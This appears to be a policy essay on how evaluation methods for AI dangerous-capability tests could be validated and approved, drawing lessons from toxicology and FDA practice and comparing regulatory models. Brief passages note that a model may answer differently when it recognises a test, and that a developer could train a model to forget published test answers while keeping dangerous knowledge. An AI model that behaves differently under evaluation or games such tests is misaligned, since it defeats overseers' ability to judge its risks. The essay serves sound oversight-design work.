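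Acceptance was slow. Researchers published early validation results in 1989, and by 1993 the OECD had accepted the test as a screen, as Basketter (1994) notes. At that stage, laboratories could rely on a positive result but had to confirm a negative one in guinea pigs. ICCVAM received the full submission in January 1998, and three US agencies announced their acceptance in October 1999. The OECD adopted the test in April 2002, about four years after the submission and 13 years after the early results.

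### A test that its maker had vouched for

The OECD's guidance gives another example of the problems outside validation can catch. In 1994 the US Department of Transportation accepted Skin², a test that used laboratory-grown human skin to identify corrosive chemicals. The department relied on in-house data from the company that made the skin.

A European study later tested Skin² on 60 chemicals, half of them corrosive. The organisers had set the standard for success in advance, and an independent committee had chosen the chemicals. Under the protocol the department had accepted, Skin² correctly classified every non-corrosive chemical but identified only 43% of the corrosive ones, because the protocol exposed the skin for just ten seconds. Another test, EPISKIN, identified more than 80% of the corrosive chemicals and passed.

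Someone worried only about false alarms would have thought Skin² excellent.

### Approval for one context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and can also approve the tools that companies use to test them. These include biomarkers, which are measurable signs such as the level of a protein in the blood. The FDA calls this qualification, and qualifies a tool only for a stated context of use. If a protein in the blood identifies patients whose kidneys are likely to fail, the FDA might qualify it for choosing whom to enrol in a trial of a kidney drug. A company could not then assume that a drug that lowers the protein also protects kidneys, because that would be a different context of use and would need its own evidence.

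ACRP's *FDA Guidance Spells Out New Drug Development Tool Communication Process* (2020) describes three stages. The applicant first sends a letter of intent giving the scientific rationale for the tool, which the FDA takes three months to review. The applicant can submit a qualification plan only if the FDA accepts the letter. ACRP says the FDA reviews the plan in about three months, though Pink Sheet, a trade publication, had earlier reported an FDA proposal of six to eight. The last submission is a full package that describes the studies, analyses and results in detail, and the FDA takes ten months to review it. The reviews add up to 16 months or more, not counting the applicant's research time.

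Once the FDA has qualified a tool, any company can use it in the same context without asking again. Qualification is voluntary. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, a company may also use an unqualified tool, or one qualified for something else, if the FDA division reviewing its drug agrees.

### Drugs that improved the proxy and killed patients

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why the context matters. Some people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which doctors regarded as a warning of sudden death. Several drugs suppressed these heartbeats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would also save lives.

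The investigators first tested whether the drugs improved patients' heartbeats. The drugs did so in about three-quarters of patients, and only those patients entered the main comparison, in which a random half continued on an active drug and the rest got a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already improved on the proxy.

The investigators stopped the trial of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated.

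*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure or further non-fatal heart attacks, so a study that tracked only these milder outcomes would have missed the danger. The paper could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

Irregular heartbeats failed as a way to judge a treatment that acted on them directly, though they could still have been a good way to predict which untreated patients would die. AI developers could make the same mistake with a set of questions about pathogens. The questions might rank ordinary models by danger fairly well, but if a developer uses training to remove the answers from a model, a lower score is weak evidence that the model is safer, because the training acted on the proxy. Approval to use the questions for ranking models should not extend to using them to show that this kind of training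 worked.

### How much carries over to AI

Toxicologists can build a library of reference chemicals and reuse it for decades, because a chemical such as nickel sulfate is the same substance now as it was in 1998. But AI models improve so quickly that a test for them could easily go out of date before anyone approved it. At the 131-day doubling time on METR's revised tasks, the leading time horizon would grow about 13-fold during 16 months of FDA-style review, and more than 3,000-fold in the time between the mouse test's submission and its adoption by the OECD.

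AI evaluators also have almost no outcomes to check a proxy against. The CAST investigators could detect a bad proxy because 89 people in the trial died within months. If deaths had been a hundred times rarer, they would have expected fewer than one and learned nothing about survival. Toxicologists had plenty of known allergens but hardly any chemicals known to be safe for people, so they could measure misses much better than false alarms. AI evaluators have the opposite problem, at least in biology, because they have many harmless models and no confirmed dangerous ones.

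When human data are lacking, the OECD allows developers of a new test to use animal data as the reference. The nearest equivalent in AI is an uplift trial or a limit eval. Either is a reasonable substitute, but a new test's agreement with it would not show how often both were wrong. The mouse test's 89% agreement with guinea pig tests has the same limitation.

Unlike a mouse's immune response, an AI model's answers may change if the model recognises the test. Toxicology laboratories code chemicals so that staff don't know which one they are testing. Testers can similarly hide a model's name from the people who grade its answers, and they should, since it takes little effort. They would also have to hide the test from the model, and neither toxicology nor drug regulation offers a method for that.

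In slides on the OECD's guidance for validating toxicology tests, Zuang (2023) calls the principles of validation universal but says the process no longer reflects the state of the art, partly because of computer models and organs-on-chips. A revision is under way and, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, will clarify when a method is ready for validation. AI regulators would do well to borrow the principles without the timetable.

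Approving a test for a specific context of use is the practice that transfers best to AI, because it doesn't depend on stable subjects or outcome data. An approval could allow developers to use a test to clear text-only models for release without biological safeguards, given a specified amount of elicitation, but not to justify continuing a training run. It could also list what the test is known to miss, as ICCVAM did with metals.

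Reviewing the plan before the results is also worth copying, especially in AI, where the evidence will rarely be conclusive. Independent reviewers and coded samples are worth copying too, since the Skin² case suggests that they can reveal faults that a test's maker has missed or not mentioned. The same reviewers should assess an old AI test and its replacement, because otherwise a crude test could stay in use just because it came first.

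Approving a test quickly is harder, but toxicology has two shortcuts. The first is one-way acceptance, which the mouse test had in 1993. An AI company could likewise use a new test's results to add safeguards, but not to remove any, during the validation study.

The other shortcut is for tests that closely resemble an approved one. After the European study of 60 chemicals, experts picked 12 of them, six corrosive and six not, for checking new skin models of the same type. Catching all six corrosive chemicals shows only that a test's sensitivity is probably above 61%. That would be far too weak by itself, but the larger study has already shown that this type of test works. AI testers could likewise check a corrected answer key or new testing software by rerunning a small standard set of models, and save the full study for tests that measure something new. They would have to keep adding recent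 models to the set, and approval would need an expiry date, because a test that worked on last year's models may fail on newer ones.

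## Who approves evaluation methods for AI

A chemist who wants to replace an allergy test in the United States can submit the evidence to ICCVAM, which organises a review, and the agencies then decide whether to accept the method. An AI developer with a better test for biological risk has nowhere to submit it. Many politicians and companies now want some kind of licensing for AI, but they use the word for three different decisions:

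| Decision | Question it answers | Situation in the US and EU in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a method | Is this test good enough for a particular decision? | No public body appears to do this for dangerous-capability tests |
| Accrediting an evaluator | Is this organisation competent and independent enough to run the tests? | Several US bills would introduce it, and the EU describes the qualifications an evaluator needs but issues no licences |
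| Permitting a model | May this company train, use or release this model? | Neither has a standing permit system, but the US government has blocked models case by case |

These decisions can go wrong separately. An accredited laboratory that followed the accepted protocol for Skin², the corrosion test, would still have missed more than half of the corrosive chemicals. A regulator deciding whether to permit a model also has to rely on some test. If nobody has settled whether that test is any good, the company and the regulator will argue about it just before a launch.

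The US government came closest to licensing AI models in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of some frontier models before release, according to PPC Land (2026). Ten days later, the government's export-control order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. The think tank Third Way calls this ad hoc governance. It says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests models, has a budget of $15 million, which is too little to assess models systematically.

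### Companies approve their own tests

For now, each developer approves its own tests. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises, the leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The board can reverse a decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions. The board approved changes to the policy itself after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

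These bodies make decisions about models and policy documents. Based on published evidence, neither company appears to require separate approval before staff replace a test. Anthropic could therefore use a new grading rubric in the Opus 4 trial while leaving the threshold at 2.8, and later release Opus 5 without any uplift trial.

Disclosure rules give outsiders a partial view of such changes. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its safety framework. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

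A company can replace a test without changing its framework. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and have another "for real". If staff work mainly from the second document, the company may be able to change that document without giving the justification SB 53 requires.

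Publishing a plan also doesn't show that anyone follows it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares this to a law that required Walmart to report its income but provided no auditors to check the figure.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act is binding, and following its voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to comply. The European Commission (2025) published the code's safety and security chapter in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

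The chapter covers methods in more detail than any of the American texts. Signatories must run evaluations with internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. They will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Under the preamble, if a developer can show that a more efficient method leads to equal or better safety, that method should count as an advance in the state of the art and be considered for wider use.

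A developer with a cheaper test could cite that passage, but the chapter provides no procedure for applying it. The developer would have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as part of its general case for compliance. The AI Office would not issue an approval that other companies could rely on, whereas the FDA does so when it qualifies a tool for a context of use. The word "conclusively" would also be very hard to satisfy, because the test would need very high sensitivity, and nobody has enough dangerous models to demonstrate that.

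According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the chapter still requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, despite talk of removing the requirement. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, but they don't need a licence. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

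The first exemption depends partly on whether the two models have comparable benchmark scores, so a crude proxy can determine whether a model gets a more careful test. A developer that can't find an evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories must also submit a report on each model before releasing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers the company's risk analysis, its safeguards and any external evaluations. Signatories must explain changes to their safety frameworks in a changelog. The AI Office can therefore see what a company tested and ask why, which the American public can't do.

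### American bills and the White House Accord

In 2025, California legislators proposed two ways to oversee evaluators. As introduced, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. Each organisation would have to submit a plan explaining how it would audit models, so the attorney general would approve its methods indirectly. The attorney general could also withdraw a designation if advances in technology made the organisation's methods obsolete. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol in a public register and let people report misconduct, but the register would not show whether an auditor's tests work.

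*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, groups Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills. Transparency rules can require a company to describe its tests but leave the choice of tests to the company.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An earlier draft from two of the bill's sponsors gave the licensing job to CAISI, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed evaluators.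 Neither account describes a procedure for approving a test.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Each company commits to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not prescribe a testing method or create a government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

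The outside evaluator's task is to check whether controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under a narrow reading, the evaluator could accept the company's intentions without questioning them, for example by confirming that the company ran its biology quiz correctly without asking whether the quiz measures how dangerous the model is. The wording allows a more thorough review but doesn't require one.

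The government may go further. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report should therefore be due around the start of February 2027.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for AI legislation on 30 November. He is Anthropic's chief executive, so his company would be one of those regulated. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe them in more detail:

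1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
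4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires, and could block models that passed a threshold without them.

Anthropic has adopted parts of this voluntarily. Its waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law.

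The proposal also goes further than Anthropic's earlier draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that bill would have evaluators register with the Department of Commerce. To stop a model, the department would have to show a federal judge a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under the fifth principle, a model could be too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger.

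The principles call for accredited evaluators and a power to block models. As Stanton and Hot Air describe them, the principles don't specify who would approve the tests, even though the fifth makes a company's right to train a model depend on those tests. Amodei does want a "well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model. A company could presumably use that process to challenge a test, but only after the test had counted against it.

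OpenAI's proposed rules also leave this open. They were published eight days before Anthropic's June framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found them much more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. OpenAI later proposed a specific shared measure, perplexity.

thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they will have enough force. A company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little, and it is unclear who would judge whether a report was good enough. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI haven't fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

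### An invented application

Suppose a developer runs a four-month, $3 million uplift trial on each new model. Its staff have built a simulation in which the model guides a user through failed experiments. The simulation takes a week and costs $30,000. The developer wants to use it instead of the trial, but only to clear models for release without biological safeguards.

In a validation study, the simulation flagged all nine stand-ins for dangerous models, which supports a sensitivity of at least 72%. It also flagged half of the harmless models. The developer now wants to release a small model and a flagship. Specialists put the probability of danger at 2% for the small model and 10% for the flagship, and the simulation clears both.

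If the sensitivity is 72%, the probability of danger falls to 1.1% for the small model and 5.9% for the flagship by Bayes' rule. In the earlier worked example, safeguards were worthwhile above 1.25%. The evidence for the simulation is therefore just strong enough to justify releasing the small model without safeguards, but far too weak to justify it for the flagship.

Releasing the flagship without safeguards would be the more serious mistake. With the same losses as before, it would add 3.7 units to the expected loss, while unnecessary safeguards on the small model would add only about 0.1.

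### Leaving the choice to the developer

An internal committee could approve the simulation within days. Its members know how both models were trained and can fix a faulty question the same afternoon. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argues that outside assessments can complement internal processes but not replace them, partly because internal teams know their systems well.

A careful committee would use the simulation for the small model and keep the trial for the flagship. But a four-month trial would delay the model the company most wants to sell. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic. If the committee gave in and approved the simulation for the flagship too, outsiders might learn of the change only after release.

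### An official list of accepted tests

An agency could publish a list of tests and require developers to use one of them. Every company would then know what the agency expected, and a small developer wouldn't have to invent its own tests. No company could choose the most lenient test it could find. Scores would also be easier to compare.

If the uplift trial were on the list, the developer would have to keep running it until the agency had reviewed the simulation, which would take 16 months or more at the pace of the FDA's reviews. In the meantime, both models would need a trial or safeguards. This would protect the public from the flagship, and the developer could avoid delaying the small model by adding safeguards that the model probably doesn't need. But by the time the agency approved the simulation, the evidence would come from models well behind the latest ones.

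A bad test is also hard to remove from an approved list. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation within the year. An agency might have needed a formal review or even a lawsuit to do the same, and companies that had built their procedures around the test would have had a reason to defend it. An agency could reduce this problem by giving every approval an expiry date.

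Published tests are easy to game as well. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but on a test of dangerous capabilities they want low ones. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to forget those answers and leave the rest of its dangerous knowledge intact. An agency could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but it would need expert staff to write new ones.

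The US government may not have enough people to approve evaluation methods. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* cites reports that CAISI staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Its author, a former White House staff member, doubts that the administration can produce a good safety standard soon. CAISI's entire annual budget would pay for five of the hypothetical uplift trials.

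### An outcome standard open to any method

A regulator could instead specify the result a test must achieve and accept any method that achieves it. For example, it might require that a model released without safeguards have no more than a 1.25% chance of being dangerous. The EU's passage on equal or better results has the same aim. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI likewise wants shared standards to accommodate different technical approaches.

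This gives the right answer for both models. The developer could release the small one based on the simulation. For the flagship, it would have to run the trial, apply safeguards, or test the simulation on many more stand-ins. With the last option, the simulation would need to catch 52 out of 52 to support the 94% sensitivity that a 10% starting probability requires. A company that invents a better test can also benefit from it without waiting for an agency to update a list.

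The weakness is that nobody can observe the outcome, so the regulator has to calculate the probability of danger from the specialists' starting estimate. In the simulation, the existing evidence is enough to clear any model with a starting probability below about 2.2%. The developer would therefore have a strong incentive to argue that the flagship's starting probability was 2% rather than 10%, and a regulator without its own experts would find that hard to refute. A large company can also afford to make a more persuasive case than a small one, even if its test is no better.

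### Licensed private evaluators

Private organisations licensed by the government could supply the missing expertise and decide whether a developer's methods are good enough. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues for this arrangement, pointing out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed version. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, including the model's internals, training records and staff interviews. They would choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking those the company selected, and would protect those criteria against gaming. The auditors' conclusions would lapse automatically when key assumptions stopped being true. In the invented case, an approval that assumed a starting probability of 2% would not cover the flagship.

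The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any company deception that mattered to their findings. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and reduce their reliance on the company's claims.

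An evaluator at that level could check the nine stand-ins and decide within weeks. A careful one would accept the simulation for the small model and refuse it for the flagship. But a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose each of three evaluators has an independent 30% chance of wrongly accepting the simulation for the flagship. A developer that can ask all three has a $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, chance of finding at least one that accepts it.

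Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping around in this way. They also want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from a company they audit, and depend less on that company for income. An "auditor of auditors" would enforce professional standards and could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, but the government would have the final say on the standards. They model this proposal on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

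#### Capture and delay

Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, argues that these separations would be a sham. In its view, almost everyone with the skills to evaluate frontier models belongs to a movement that Anthropic and its associates built and funded, so Amodei's law would let his friends audit his competitors. The article cites social and financial ties but no audit that they distorted. Still, the pool of qualified people is small, and the EU's exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator suggests that the code's drafters expected a shortage. A licensing system that started with few evaluators would have trouble keeping them independent.

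Hot Air also quotes a critic who objects that Anthropic's sample legislation covers models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. But The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework covers only developers that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If compute were the only criterion, the legislation would be a serious burden on small companies.

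David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is more concerned about delay. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling a proposed private testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expects approval queues to delay models while China catches up.

His objection applies mainly to permits for models, because every new model would have to join the queue. Approving a method could shorten the wait, because developers and evaluators could then reuse it without arguing about it each time. In the hypothetical example, approving the simulation would cut each suitable model's wait from four months to a week.

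### What happens to the two models

| Who decides | When the developer can use the simulation | Small model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Within days | Released without safeguards | Possibly released without safeguards |
| An agency with an official list | After 16 months or more | Needs a trial or safeguards | Needs a trial or safeguards |
| A regulator with an outcome standard | Once it accepts the evidence | Released without safeguards | Needs a trial, safeguards or a larger validation study |
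| A licensed evaluator | Within weeks | Released without safeguards | Depends on the evaluator's independence |

The official list is slow, but in this example it leads only to the less serious mistake, so it works better than leaving the choice to a developer that gives in to commercial pressure. The outcome standard is the only option whose rule treats the two models differently, but applying it takes expertise that regulators may lack. An agency could therefore set the standard and have licensed evaluators apply it, as long as the agency assigned the evaluator so that the developer couldn't choose a lenient one. If the evaluator also had to publish each decision about a method and the reasons for it, other developers could use the simulation for models like the small one, and critics could check whether the evidence supported the decision.
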